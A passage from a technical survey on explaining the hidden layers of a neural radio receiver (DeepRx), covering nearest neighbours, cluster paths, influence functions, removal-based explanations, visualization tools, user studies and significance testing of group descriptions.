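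| 5 | 12 dB | 240 ns | 25 m/s | 2.6% |

The neighbours have similar SNRs and long delay spreads, but their speeds cover most of the range. If delay spread did not affect the layer's output, all five neighbours would have delay spreads of at least 240 nanoseconds in only about one in 2,600 searches. The neighbours' average error rate is 3.0%. If the average for all simulated inputs between 10 and 13 dB is 0.9%, noise alone does not explain the errors, and the engineer has a reason to examine how the receiver handles long delays. The error rates should come from inputs outside the training set, since the network may do better on inputs it was trained on.

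Neighbours found in a real DeepRx layer would probably have less in common. Probes could not recover delay spread from the layer's activations, so the neighbours might share only a similar SNR. Even then, their error rates would show whether the receiver's errors on this input are normal for that amount of noise.

Every input has a nearest neighbour, however unusual it is. A signal with a delay spread of 1,000 nanoseconds would also get five neighbours, none with a delay spread above 300 nanoseconds, and an engineer who trusted their descriptors would greatly underestimate the signal's delay spread. She should therefore compare the signal's distances to its neighbours with the usual distances between known inputs.

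The choice of layer also matters. In *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method*, Yadav and Chaudhuri (2021) measured how often the label of an image's nearest training image matches the network's prediction. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the two matched for 32.8% of test images when neighbours were found in the first layer and 88.1% in the last. Neighbours in an early layer are therefore a poor guide to the network's prediction, although they do give information about that layer.

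Storage can be a problem too. For DeepRx's 800,000 training inputs, the full activations of layer B1-PRE would take up about 550 gigabytes. Averaging each feature map reduces this to 0.2 gigabytes.

### Paths through the layers

A list of neighbours covers one layer at a time, but *PathFinder* (İrsoy and Alpaydın, 2022) follows an input through several. It clusters the activations of each layer with k-means and records which cluster the input falls into. The sequence of cluster numbers is the input's path. A Sankey diagram shows all the paths together, with wider bands between clusters where more inputs move from one to the other.

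In a network that reads handwritten digits, four paths covered 97.3% of the zeros. The paths began in different clusters, which corresponded to four ways of writing a zero, and met in the same cluster one layer later. A few zeros (0.14%) instead passed through a cluster that mostly contained sixes. İrsoy and Alpaydın suggest using such rare paths to find outliers.

They also applied the method to a recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step, and clustered its activations after each step. The input was a list of pen coordinates tracing a digit. The digits 2, 3 and 7 shared a cluster while the pen drew their common upper curve. The sevens left the cluster once the stroke had gone far enough down, and the threes later separated from the twos. The researchers could see this only because pen coordinates can be drawn as a recognizable shape.

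Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Cluster Paths*, developed the idea further and proposed four measures for judging a set of paths.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Complexity | The numbers of clusters in the layers, multiplied together |
| Weighted purity | The share of inputs that belong to the most common class on their path |
| Faithfulness | How often a random forest that receives only the path predicts the network's output |
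| Path agreement | The share of layers in which an input stays in the same cluster after a small change |

With three layers of three clusters each, for example, the complexity is 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. If a little noise changes an input's path from 0-2-1 to 0-2-2, the path agreement is two-thirds.

Kroeger and Bindschaedler first tested whether paths reveal a planted shortcut. They added a red patch to most of the cat pictures and a blue patch to most of the dog pictures, then trained a network to tell cats from dogs. They then counted what was on each path.

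| Path | Cats | Dogs | Patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0-1-1-1 | 52 | 4,526 | 4,576 blue, 2 red |
| 1-0-0-0 | 4,531 | 41 | 4,567 red, a few others |
| 1-0-0-2 | 416 | 431 | A mixture of colours |

You can read this table without looking at any pictures because the researchers had a record of every patch. A DeepRx developer could likewise count the inputs on each path that have one pilot step and those that have two.

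The researchers also point out that purity fell from 0.96 to 0.54 when they randomised the patch colours. This adds little to the evidence from the patch counts, because the network's accuracy also fell, from 96.5% to 54%. Any paths that followed the network's predictions would have lost purity, whatever the predictions were based on.

To measure faithfulness, they used a network that sorts portraits by hair colour into five classes. Five clusters in the final layer predicted 71% of its outputs. Adding the clusters from earlier layers raised this to 81%, and using 15 final clusters raised it to about 90%, where it levelled off. A few cluster numbers cannot encode the thousands of bits that DeepRx outputs, so a developer would have to test whether the path predicts a summary, such as the bit error rate.

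When the researchers shifted the portraits by up to 5% of their width and height, path agreement fell to 80.6% while accuracy was still 91.1%. They interpret the drop in agreement as an early warning that a network's internal responses are drifting. But an input near the border between two clusters can change clusters by moving only slightly, and more clusters mean more borders. A changed path may therefore reflect a trivial change in the activations.

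These borders would be a serious problem for DeepRx, because k-means would cut the receiver's continuous band of activations into pieces. Two almost identical signals could fall on opposite sides of a border in every layer and so have entirely different paths. Reporting how close each input came to the next cluster would reveal such cases.

Larger networks also have too many paths to read. Kroeger and Bindschaedler clustered four layers of a vision transformer, a type of image network, giving 800,000 possible paths. The images followed 28,712 of them, and the thousand most common paths covered only 47% of the images. To find what a layer contributes, they compared groups of images whose paths differed only in that layer, and asked a language model to name the visible difference. With radio data, the developer could compare the two groups' descriptors instead. If the groups differed mainly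 in SNR, that layer would be using SNR to separate signals that the other clustered layers group together.

Rare paths can also reveal out-of-distribution inputs, a kind not found in the training data. To detect them, the researchers clustered six statistics of each layer's activations, such as the mean and the variance. Their detector marks every layer in which an input fits its cluster poorly, and flags the input if few training inputs share the resulting path. When set to accept 95% of familiar images, it missed 6–7% of unfamiliar ones on average, compared with 38–84% for deep k-nearest neighbours.

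The comparison may overstate the detector's performance, because the researchers chose its number of clusters using images from a collection that also supplied one of the seven test sets. Even a reliable detector would not show what caused an alarm.

### Tracing an error to training examples

Influence functions, which guided the fine-tuning of DeepRx in the first section, estimate how far a given training example raised or lowered the error on one input. The direct way to find out what an example contributes is to leave it out and retrain, but for DeepRx that would mean training the receiver 800,000 times. The influence formula needs only the finished network:

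influence = −g_testᵀ H⁻¹ g_train

Here g_train and g_test are the gradients of the loss on the training example and on the input under investigation. Each gradient lists how much the loss changes as each weight changes. The matrix *H*, called the Hessian, describes how the average gradient over all the training data changes as the weights change. The formula computes how the weights would shift if the training example counted for more, then how that shift would change the error on the input. A negative result means the example helps reduce that error.

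For example, a model with a single weight *w* outputs *w* for every input, and its loss is half the squared error. If the training targets are 1, 2 and 6, training sets *w* to their average, 3. If the correct output for a new input is 4, the gradient, *w* minus the target, is −1 for the new input and 2, 1 and −3 for the training examples. *H* is 1, so the influences are 2, 1 and −3. The example with target 6 helps because it pulls the output up towards 4.

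The formula predicts that leaving out this example would raise the loss on the new input by 1, but the loss actually rises by 2.6. The formula gets the direction right but underestimates the increase because it treats effects as proportional to the size of the change, which is accurate only for small changes. Leaving out one example in 800,000 is a much smaller change than leaving out one in three.

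In a neural network, *H* has one row and one column per weight, so nobody can calculate its inverse directly. For DeepRx, Tuononen and colleagues approximated it with its 40 most important directions, which still took about as much computation as three passes over the training data. They also divided each score by the square root of the example's influence on itself. This keeps unusual examples, which affect almost everything, from filling the list.

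They then fine-tuned the trained receiver for three steps, with 24 examples per step drawn from the fifty most helpful. This closed 47.8% of the gap to the benchmark on the worst input, compared with 13.9% for random examples. Across ten repetitions, the standard deviations were 8.5 and 19.5 percentage points, respectively.

The 47.8% is the best result from eight versions of the influence calculation, all tested on that same input. The other seven closed between 10% and 37% of the gap, and three of them did no better than random examples. The chosen version also closed 65.6% of the gap on a receiver trained with 200,000 examples. This makes luck a less likely explanation, but a fair estimate would need inputs that were not used to choose the version.

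After about fifteen steps of fine-tuning, random examples worked as well as the helpful ones. On the receiver trained with the full data set, fine-tuning with either kind of example also made the results on other inputs worse. Training the receiver to do worse on the most harmful examples ruined it.

To turn this into an explanation, a developer could compare the descriptors of the fifty helpful examples with those of the background set. Fifty examples are enough because the average delay spread of fifty random inputs typically differs from the overall average of 155 nanoseconds by only about 12. An average of 230 would clearly show that the helpful examples have unusually large delay spreads. The developer should also list the most helpful examples for some unrelated inputs. If the same fifty appear every time, they are good training examples in general and don't help explain this error.

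Influence scores are hard to verify because training involves chance. Yadav and Chaudhuri removed a test image's nearest neighbours from the training set, retrained the network and checked whether its prediction for that image changed. On CIFAR-10, the prediction changed for 21.2% of test images when they removed one neighbour and for 19.5% when they removed twenty. Removing the most influential examples had a similar effect, although they searched only 1,000 training images for those examples.

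Yadav and Chaudhuri suggest that the remaining images contain enough information to make up for the missing ones, but that does not explain why removing a single image would change a fifth of the predictions. Two networks trained from different random starting points may disagree about that many images. Yadav and Chaudhuri do not report retraining with nothing removed, which would have shown whether this was the cause.

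*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) makes a similar point about leave-one-out retraining in general, calling it "not broken, just noisy". It proposes comparing the results of many training runs with and without an example. The scores also change from run to run. *f-INE* (2025) proposes a version designed to account for this variation, and its scores varied 64% less over three runs than those of LESS, an earlier method.

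More training runs do not remove every source of error. According to *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025), the formula assumes that training fully converged and that any retraining would start from the finished weights. *Under the Influence* (2026) adds that influence functions tend to miss the effects of examples as a group. If a receiver learns the same thing from a thousand recordings of fast users, removing any one changes almost nothing, so each would get a score near zero even if the receiver could not handle fast users without the whole group.

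### Removing parts until the decision changes

A network's result can be explained by removing parts of the input until the result changes. Pevný and Somol (2017), in *Discriminative models for multi-instance problems with tree-structure*, trained a network to detect infected computers from five minutes of web traffic. Its output is positive for an infected computer and negative for a clean one. To explain a positive output, a program runs the network again without the requests to one server, and does this for each server in turn. It then permanently removes the server whose absence lowers the output most and repeats the process with the rest. When the output becomes negative, the removed servers are the explanation.

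| Server removed | Output of the network |
|---|---|
| Inkstuds, a podcast site | 4.84 |
| Podtrac, a source of podcast feeds | 2.07 |
| YouTube | 0.21 |
| Wikimedia | 0.18 |

These seem to be the outputs before each removal, since the program stops only once the output is below zero. Most of the fall therefore came from the first two servers. The researchers found a report that hackers had used the Inkstuds site to spread malware, which supports the first entry. They also note that known malware had contacted the other three. The contact with YouTube and Wikimedia is weak evidence, because many clean computers contact them too.

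The last two rows also show how removal can mislead. Removing YouTube lowered the output by only 0.03, but removing Wikimedia afterwards lowered it by more than 0.18. This network keeps only the strongest response to any server, so the two may have triggered the same unit, in which case removing one would make little difference while the other remained. When evidence is duplicated, testing one part at a time can underrate both parts.

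The method suits network traffic partly because each request belongs to a server whose name is on record. The neural network received 36 statistics for each request, such as the length of the address and its share of vowels, and none of them were based on the server's name. An analyst would learn little from a list of vowel frequencies, but the explanation can name the servers instead.

It also helps that malware usually adds traffic without blocking any, so deleting the requests it added leaves roughly what the computer would have sent if it were clean. The result is still an ordinary input, because computers contact different numbers of servers.

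In *Nested Multiple Instance Learning in Modelling of HTTP network traffic* (2020), Pevný and Dědič argue that malware has a reason not to interfere with a user's requests, since the user might notice. As a counterexample, they note that malware can disable an antivirus program, which then stops requesting updates. Removing requests from the input can never identify a missing request as the reason for a decision. They think this matters little here, because many clean computers have no antivirus program and don't send these requests either.

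A related method looks for the smallest part of an input that is enough to keep the decision. *Explaining Classifiers Trained on Raw Hierarchical Multiple-Instance Data* (Pevný, Lisý and colleagues, 2022) applied it to reports on the behaviour of computer programs. The reports had about 99,000 entries on average. This method and removal can give different answers. If a computer contacted two malicious servers and either would be enough for an "infected" verdict, removal lists both, while the smallest sufficient part contains only one.

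The most thorough version of the search took 8,375 seconds per report and always found a single entry that was enough by itself. A faster version ranked the entries by their gradients and searched the report from the top level down. It took 38 seconds and returned 1.56 entries on average. On artificial data with known correct answers, the better searches returned fewer than 0.1 unnecessary entries per explanation.

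One of these short explanations exposed a serious fault. A single entry, the date and time when the analysis started, was enough to decide the verdict. The researchers realised that they had collected the malware and the clean programs in different periods, and the network had learned to tell the periods apart. They standardised all the time fields and retrained the network. A developer could have found this fault without understanding the rest of the report, but would have needed the field names.

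DeepRx's input has named parts too, such as antennas, time steps and pilots. But noise and delay affect every sample, so deleting samples can't leave a clean signal. Replacing some samples with zeros would also create an input unlike anything in the training data, and the network might make errors for that reason alone.

With a simulated input, a developer can remove a condition instead of a part of the input. The developer can simulate the same bits again with less noise, a shorter delay spread or a slower user, and see which change makes the errors disappear. Each change takes one simulation and one run of the network, or a few more if the developer repeats it with fresh noise. More than one change may work. If a signal at 8 dB fails with a delay spread of 280 nanoseconds, either raising the SNR or shortening the delay spread might fix it, and a developer who stopped after the first success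 would attribute the errors to only one of the two conditions.

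## Showing the explanations to developers

The methods described so far produce groups, rules, sets of units and lists of neighbours, which a developer has to read on a screen. Researchers designed most of the display tools for photographs or text, so the tools show examples and leave the interpretation to the viewer. This fails for radio samples, but the tools also show activations, errors and recorded properties of the inputs, which remain useful when nobody can read the examples.

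### Inputs and units in one matrix

*ACTIVIS* (Kahng, Andrews and colleagues, 2017) describes a tool built with more than 15 engineers, researchers and data scientists at Facebook. These developers liked to follow single inputs through a network when the inputs were easy to read, such as sentences. When an input consisted of thousands of numerical features, some found it more helpful to compare subsets of inputs, such as articles on different topics.

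ActiVis therefore shows a matrix with one column per unit. Each row is either a single input or a subset of inputs. For a subset, each cell contains the unit's average activation. Developers can define subsets by any recorded property, including labels, predictions and conditions such as "age above 20". A matrix for four units of a radio receiver might look like this (the numbers are invented).

| Row | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C | Unit D |
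|---|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs below 0 dB | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| All inputs from 0 to 12 dB | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| All inputs above 12 dB | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| One input at 18 dB with many bit errors | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Units A and B respond to the last input as they do to very noisy signals, although its SNR is high. Unit D responds to it three times as strongly as to the average input in any SNR range. Without looking at the samples, a developer could notice this and then add a row for inputs with long delay spreads to check whether unit D also responds strongly to them.

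As with Krug's profiles, an average can hide differences within a subset, so the last input may be less unusual than it looks. One researcher at Facebook asked for more detail than averages, so Kahng and colleagues tried adding each unit's variance and distribution. Other researchers warned that these could still hide patterns across several units. The final version instead has a two-dimensional map of the inputs next to the matrix. The map is made with t-SNE, an algorithm that places inputs with similar activations close together. When a developer points at a row, the map highlights the inputs in that subset, showing whether they are close together or spread out.

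ActiVis can also sort the columns by their values in one row. With 64 units, sorting by the "below 0 dB" row would put the units that respond most to noise on the left, so that any input with a similar pattern stands out. Averaging the activations for all subsets takes only about as long as testing the network, and Kahng and colleagues ran the tool on a data set of five million training examples.

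Two engineers and a data scientist at Facebook tried the tool on their own text classifiers, thinking aloud as they worked. Each session lasted an hour, including 20 minutes of questions about how the participant normally worked. Both engineers kept collections of test sentences with known answers, such as "Let's take a cab" for a network that detects when somebody needs transport. They liked being able to compare the activations for these sentences with those for a whole class. The data scientist found that some texts with very different content produced unexpectedly similar activations, and that some units never became active. She suspected that the training settings were at fault and decided to change them.

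The sessions are only weak evidence that ActiVis helps, because three people took part and the tool was not compared with another. Kahng and colleagues also do not say whether the changed settings improved the network. The sessions do show which observations depend on readable data. The data scientist had to read the texts to be surprised that their activations were similar, but anyone can see that a unit is never active, even if the data mean nothing to them. Test cases would also work for a receiver, since a developer can simulate a few inputs under familiar conditions and keep them as reference rows.

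The paper's example with numerical features is closer to the radio case, but it is an imagined scenario. In it, a researcher called Alice works on a network that ranks content using thousands of features. She splits each of the 50 most important features into a few ranges, makes a row for each range, and finds a unit that responds to only one of these ranges. Kahng and colleagues based the scenario on discussions with Facebook staff, but they did not observe anybody doing this.

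### Browsing groups, and asking people to name them

In ActiVis, the developer chooses the subsets, whereas the NAP Magnifying Glass, which Bäuerle and colleagues built for their clustering method, displays the groups the algorithm found. Its overview lists the groups in one layer, starting with the most persistent, and represents each group by its most stable images. Charts show how labels or other recorded properties are distributed within each group. A second view compares selected groups side by side, showing the average, quartiles and range of every unit's activation.

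The third view follows one image through the layers by showing every group that contains it. In ResNet50, a photograph of a moving van was first in a group of objects in nature, then in a group of vehicles, and finally among other moving vans. The tool also marks images that the network classified incorrectly.

The charts and activation statistics would work for DeepRx, with SNR and delay spread in place of labels. The other features would be less useful, even with the thumbnails removed. Persistence is a poor way to order DeepRx's groups, because most of them scored close to zero. An error rate would have to replace the error mark, since each input has thousands of bits that DeepRx can get right or wrong. Following an input through the layers would often show only that it was in the giant group or unclustered. Showing the SNRs, delay spreads and speeds of its nearest neighbours in each layer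 would be more informative.

Bäuerle and colleagues also checked whether different people would describe a group in the same way. They sent eight machine-learning practitioners the groups of images from four figures in their paper, without the names of the layers or concepts, and asked for a short title for each group. Agreement was high. For a group of upright handwritten 1s, the practitioners gave titles like "straight line" or "straight one". For another group, most wrote "animals that can fly" or "winged animals". The researchers used these answers to name the groups in the paper.

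They call the study small and informal. They had also already picked the groups as illustrations, so these were probably easier to name than most. Even so, the agreement is some evidence that the photographs in each group have something visible in common, because eight people would be unlikely to give the same title to a random set.

The same study would not work with radio samples, because the participants could not name anything in them. Giving them a table of descriptors would not help. If eight engineers read that a group has an average SNR of −6 dB and that the background average is 7.5 dB, they will probably all write "noisy signals". They would agree just as well about noisy inputs picked at random from the simulator. Their agreement would show that the table was clear, but not that the layer had formed a meaningful group.

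### Maps and graphs made of synthetic images

Some tools show software-generated pictures instead of real examples. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) justifies this by describing raw activations as "just vectors of unitless numbers", which people cannot easily interpret. To make an atlas, the researchers ran a million photographs through InceptionV1, an image classifier, and recorded the activations at one random position in each. They arranged these activations on a two-dimensional map with UMAP, divided the map into a grid, and averaged the activations in each cell. Software then generated an image for each cell that would produce roughly that average.

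The resulting map shows animal heads in one region and text in another. In one area, the images change gradually from water to beach to rocky cliffs. The researchers caution that a change that is gradual on the map may not be gradual in the original activations.

For DeepRx, the generated inputs would be as hard to read as real ones, but the map doesn't depend on pictures. Tuononen and colleagues drew copies of their UMAP plot side by side, one coloured by HDBSCAN group and each of the others by a different descriptor, so that a reader can quickly compare the descriptors with the groups. With a million inputs, the dots would cover one another, so the atlas's grid would help. Each cell could show the median SNR of its inputs, with a mark if the SNR varies widely. As in some published atlases, the cell's size could show how many inputs it contains.

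*SUMMIT* (Hohman, Park and colleagues, 2019) also shows the connections between units. For each image of a class, the tool records which units respond most strongly and which units in the previous layer contribute most to each of them. It counts these over all the images in the class. It then selects the units to display with PageRank, an algorithm that rates an item highly if other highly rated items point to it. The tool draws one graph for the whole class, with a synthetic image for each unit and thicker lines for stronger influences. Pointing at a unit brings up ten of the real image patches that activate it most.

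The graph for the tench begins with units for fingers, hands and people, and the first fish features appear only in a middle layer. Bäuerle and colleagues later found the same fault by clustering. Hohman and colleagues compared the tench with the lionfish, which people rarely hold because of its venomous spines, and the lionfish graph had no units for people.

The researchers also found five units that were highly active for every class but did not represent anything in the photographs. One responded to the frame of the image. They removed these units and recalculated all the graphs. A developer could find similar units in a receiver without using pictures, because they would appear in the graph for every condition. The developer could then check whether these units were active mainly at the edges of the grid.

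Hohman and colleagues illustrate Summit with their own explorations. They had planned long-term studies with other users but had not yet run them. The table shows how a developer might adapt the displays to a receiver.

| Tool | What to keep | What to show instead of pictures or text |
|---|---|---|
| ActiVis | The matrix of inputs and units | Descriptors and error rate of each input |
| NAP Magnifying Glass | Activation statistics and charts of recorded properties | A written report on each group |
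| Activation atlas | The map and its grid | Median and spread of one descriptor in each cell |
| Summit | The graph of units and influences | A small plot of each unit's average activation against SNR |

DeepRx has no classes, so Summit also needs something to replace them. A developer could make one graph for clean inputs with many bit errors and another for equally clean inputs with few bit errors, then look for units that appear in only one graph.

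### A one-page report on a group

A developer who cannot look at a group's members needs a written summary that includes what it fails to explain. The following report uses invented numbers to describe a group in one layer of a neural receiver.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Size | 1,200 of 40,000 inputs (3%); another 31% of the inputs are unclustered |
| SNR | Middle half of the group: 15 to 22 dB; background set: −1 to 16 dB; standardised difference: 1.1 |
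| Delay spread | Middle half of the group: 253 to 284 ns; background set: 82 to 228 ns; standardised difference: 1.4 |
| User speed | Middle half of the group: 9 to 26 m/s; background set: the same; standardised difference: 0.0 |
| Pilots | In one time step for 97% of the group and 50% of the background set |
| Best short rule | SNR above 12 dB, delay spread above 240 ns and pilots in one time step; 1,540 inputs satisfy it, including 1,080 members |
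| Members that break the rule | 120: 40 have an SNR of 9 to 12 dB, 44 have a delay spread of 220 to 240 ns, and 36 have pilots in two time steps |
| Bit error rate | Group: 2.4%; other inputs with similar SNRs: 0.3%; background set: 11% |
| Typical member | Input 10482: 19 dB, 271 ns, one pilot step |
| Borderline member | Input 31077: 10 dB, 243 ns, one pilot step |
| Close non-member | Input 8816: 18 dB, 266 ns, one pilot step |
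| Units involved | Units 11 and 38 are 1.6 and 1.2 standard deviations above their background averages; unit 52 is 1.1 below |
| Stability | A matching group appeared in 8 of 10 fresh samples of inputs |
| Still undescribed | 460 inputs satisfy the rule but are not members, and no recorded descriptor separates them from the members |

The report compares the group's error rate with two others because either comparison alone could mislead. The rate is far lower than that of the background set, which includes many very noisy signals. But it is eight times that of other inputs with similar SNRs, so the receiver seems to have trouble with long delays when it gets only one set of pilots. A developer could simulate more training data under these conditions.

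Most of the members that break the rule only just miss one of the thresholds, so 12 dB and 240 nanoseconds are approximate limits. The 36 members with two pilot steps contradict the rule more clearly and deserve a closer look. So do the 460 non-members, which make up 30% of the inputs that satisfy the rule. If the explanation didn't list these non-members, a developer might assume that every clean signal with a long delay spread and one pilot step belonged to the group.

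Each input number should link to the simulator's settings, including the random seed, so that the developer can recreate the input exactly. Inputs 10482 and 8816 have almost the same recorded conditions, but only one belongs to the group. The developer could simulate both again with new bits and noise to see whether the difference remains.

A report on the giant group in DeepRx's layer B1-PRE would have nothing distinctive to list. The software should still show the report, because a developer who saw only the small groups with striking descriptions would get the wrong idea of the layer. For a continuous band like the one in DeepRx, the same format could describe one stretch, with a note that the developer chose its endpoints.

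### What user studies have tested

No controlled study appears to have tested whether descriptions of a layer's groups help developers or specialists understand a network that processes non-visual data, such as signals or sensor readings. The closest studies test explanations of single inputs or of a model's overall behaviour.

In *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (2021), 14 physicians thought aloud while using two tools to examine a network that sorts single heartbeats in electrocardiograms into four classes. The simpler tool showed which features were important. For each heartbeat, the other tool found the training examples with the most similar activations in a hidden layer, showed how many of them belonged to each class, and overlaid their curves. It also let the physicians edit the heartbeat and see how the output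 changed.

With the simpler tool, physicians often convinced themselves that wrong predictions were right. Some abandoned their own first judgement and looked for details in the heartbeat that would justify the network's answer. The neighbours helped them judge whether a prediction was reliable. When the neighbours differed, the physicians could often tell whether the heartbeat was ambiguous or the network had failed to learn the right distinction.

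This is encouraging for explanations based on a layer's activations, but the physicians knew how to read electrocardiograms. Explanations for a radio receiver would have to use the neighbours' descriptors instead of the curves, and a simulator instead of the editor.

Eini Porat, Gutman and colleagues (2026), in *INSIGHTS*, tested a way to choose which examples to show. Their program scores short windows of a time series, giving high scores to steep trends, values outside the normal range and sudden changes of direction. It then repeatedly picks the high-scoring window that differs most from those already chosen, which keeps a summary from filling up with near copies of the same event. A group report could use the same idea to choose a varied set of members.

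The researchers interviewed three intensive-care clinicians and showed them summaries of a network that predicts heart rate. One summary came from the new method, one from the strongest existing method and one from random selection. The clinicians preferred the new method, partly because it gave them a more stable understanding of the model. In a separate study with stock prices, participants who saw the new method's summaries understood the model's overall behaviour better. Both studies used time series that people can plot and read, and neither covered what a layer had learned.

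*Time is Not Enough* (2024) tested explanations given in terms of time and frequency. Participants saw plots of the average series for each class, together with the feature each method ranked most important. The researchers left out two data sets because the important features were very difficult to distinguish. This made the methods easier to compare, but it removed the cases that most resemble radio samples.

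Many researchers do no user studies. *What-If Explanations Over Time* (2026) reviews explanations that change a time series until the prediction changes, and notes that most work in that field has dealt with algorithms rather than the people who use them. *CoLaX* (2026), which presents a method for explaining time-series classifiers, states that it does not include a user study.

Asking people which explanation they prefer is not enough. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), 11 participants preferred explanations based on features, but 7 of them performed better with explanations based on examples. The length of a rule may affect how well people use it. According to *EUCA* (2021), Narayanan and colleagues studied this by asking 600 crowd workers to interpret sets of rules of varying complexity. Radio engineers might cope with longer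 rules than crowd workers, especially if the rules use terms they know.

To test whether group reports are useful, researchers could give engineers a receiver with a known fault. For example, they could train it without inputs that have both a long delay spread and one pilot step, then ask each engineer which conditions to add to the training data. Some engineers would get the group reports. The others would get only a table of error rates under different conditions, which may be enough to find the fault. The study should also include a few reports on randomly chosen inputs, because engineers may find reasons to believe in groups that do not exist, just as the physicians found reasons to believe wrong predictions.

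## Testing whether a description is true

A wrong description of radio inputs looks the same as a correct one, whereas anyone would notice if a group labelled "winged animals" consisted mostly of photographs of trucks. "Clean signals with a long delay spread" will sound plausible to an engineer even if the inputs were picked at random. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (Löffler, Lai and colleagues, 2022) points out that even a specialist can't easily judge whether an explanation of a time series reflects how the network made its decision or the features that really separate the classes.

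*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. The standard analyses of the time found brain regions that seemed to predict social emotions. The paper reports that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can similarly produce plausible explanations of neural networks with random weights. It recommends treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against explicit alternatives. For a group of radio inputs, the alternatives are that the group is an accident of the clustering, that its description fits by chance, that the pattern was already in the data, or that the network does not use it.

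### Does the group exist?

HDBSCAN calculates a group's persistence score by dividing its excess-of-mass score by its number of members and by the highest density in the tree. In the earlier example of ten inputs on a line, the group of six has a persistence score of 13.6/(6 × 3.33) = 0.68, and the two groups of three inside it have scores of 0.25 each.

The DBCV index compares two distances. In simplified form, a group's sparseness *s* is the longest step needed to get from one member to another through the group, and its separation *d* is the distance to the nearest other group:

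validity = (d − s) / max(d, s)

The index is the average validity, weighted by group size, with unclustered inputs counted as zero. In the same example, the group of six has a sparseness of 0.4 and a separation of 4.4, so its validity is 0.91. The group of three has a validity of 0.93, and the tenth input is unclustered, so the index is 0.6 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.93 = 0.82. Splitting the group of six into two groups of three would lower the index to 0.43.

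Because of the weighting, the low scores for DeepRx's layer B1-PRE almost entirely reflect its giant groups. Tuononen and colleagues report a validity of 0.058 for the giant group from the original method and 0.017 for the one from the refined method. Multiplying each figure by its group's share of the inputs gives almost exactly the overall score for that method. One group reached 0.26, but it had only six members.

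Developers cannot safely rely on either score to decide how to prepare the activations. With the refined method and a minimum group size of five, compressing the activations to 15 dimensions with UMAP raised the highest persistence in B1-PRE from 0.07 to 0.51, although the receiver and its inputs were the same.

Repeating the clustering gives better evidence. A developer can cluster two separate samples, then assign a third set of inputs to the groups from each. The Rand index is the share of input pairs on which the two results agree, meaning that both put the pair together or both keep it apart. It can be high by chance. If two clusterings each put a random 96% of the inputs in one group, they agree on about 85% of pairs. The adjusted Rand index corrects for this and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match.

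The developer should repeat the comparison with slightly different settings and with a receiver retrained from a different random starting point. Tuononen and colleagues list the lack of repeated training as a limitation of their study. Sets of units are hard to compare between receivers, because unit 11 of one receiver has no particular counterpart in another. Groups of inputs are easier to compare, because both receivers can process the same inputs.

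### Descriptions that fit by chance

A developer who compares each of a layer's 512 units with 20 descriptors makes 10,240 comparisons. A statistical test gives each comparison a p-value, the probability of seeing a connection at least this strong if there were none. Researchers commonly accept results with a p-value below 5%. Even if no unit were related to any descriptor, about 512 comparisons would pass by chance, which could make many false descriptions look convincing.

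*A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) applies a test of this kind to the labels of single neurons and marks each label with a p-value of 0.05 or more as unconfirmed. This is useful, but at that threshold about one in twenty labels with no real connection to their neuron would still pass.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the p-value limit of 0.05 by the number of comparisons, here 10,240. A result would then need a p-value below about 0.000005. This keeps the family-wise error rate, the probability of reporting even one false result, at or below 5%. But the correction is too strict when comparisons overlap. If thirty units respond almost identically, they still count as thirty separate chances of a false result, and real but weaker connections fail the test.

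A permutation test takes the overlap into account. The developer keeps the activations fixed and shuffles the descriptors among the inputs, moving each input's SNR, delay spread and speed together. This breaks every connection between units and descriptors but preserves the relations among the units and among the descriptors. After each shuffle, the developer repeats all 10,240 comparisons and records only the strongest result. After 1,000 shuffles, a result in the real data has to beat the 50th highest of the recorded values.

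Shuffling individual inputs is valid only if they are independent, as they are in DeepRx's simulator. Recordings made minutes apart in the same street are not independent, so a developer should shuffle whole recording sessions instead.

If software searched for rules, it has to repeat the entire search on every shuffled data set, which can take too long. In *Efficient Discovery of Significant Patterns with Few-Shot Resampling*, Pellegrina and Vandin (2024) reduce the number of repetitions and score each rule by its weighted relative accuracy.

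An ordinary permutation test has to locate the top 5% of chance results, which takes 1,000 to 10,000 shuffles. Pellegrina and Vandin's algorithm, FSR, estimates only the average of the best chance results and adds a mathematically derived safety margin. This takes only ten data sets with random group labels. On the hardest of their twelve test cases, FSR took five days, and Pellegrina and Vandin estimate that a permutation test would have taken a year and a half. FSR's thresholds are somewhat stricter than those of a permutation test, but where both methods finished, FSR confirmed all or most of the same rules.

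The margin matters for small groups. One part of it is

√( ln(4/δ) / (2cm) )

where δ is the permitted probability of a false result, *c* the number of random data sets and *m* the number of inputs. For δ = 0.05, ten random data sets and 40,000 inputs, this comes to 0.0023. A group with fewer than 94 members cannot score that high even with a perfect rule, so FSR could never confirm a description of DeepRx's tiny groups, which have between 5 and 14 members. Using 1,000 random data sets would shrink this part of the margin tenfold, but would also give up the gain in speed.

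Pellegrina and Vandin also tried FSR on a network layer. They trained a small convolutional network to read handwritten digits. For each of 10,000 test images, they recorded the 676 activations in the feature map of one first-layer unit. The target was whether the image showed a 1 or a 7, the digits they describe as made of straight lines. For each position in the feature map, FSR searched for an activation threshold above or below which 1s and 7s were significantly more common.

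The positions with high activations for 1s and 7s formed a vertical stroke in the middle. Those with low activations formed two rounded shapes on either side, where other digits have their curves. Mapping the results by position made them easy to read, and a developer could do the same over DeepRx's grid of time steps and subcarriers. The test rules out chance. But a first-layer unit works directly on the pixels, so its activations largely depend on where the ink is, and an untrained unit might produce much the same map.

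### Knockoffs for sparse features

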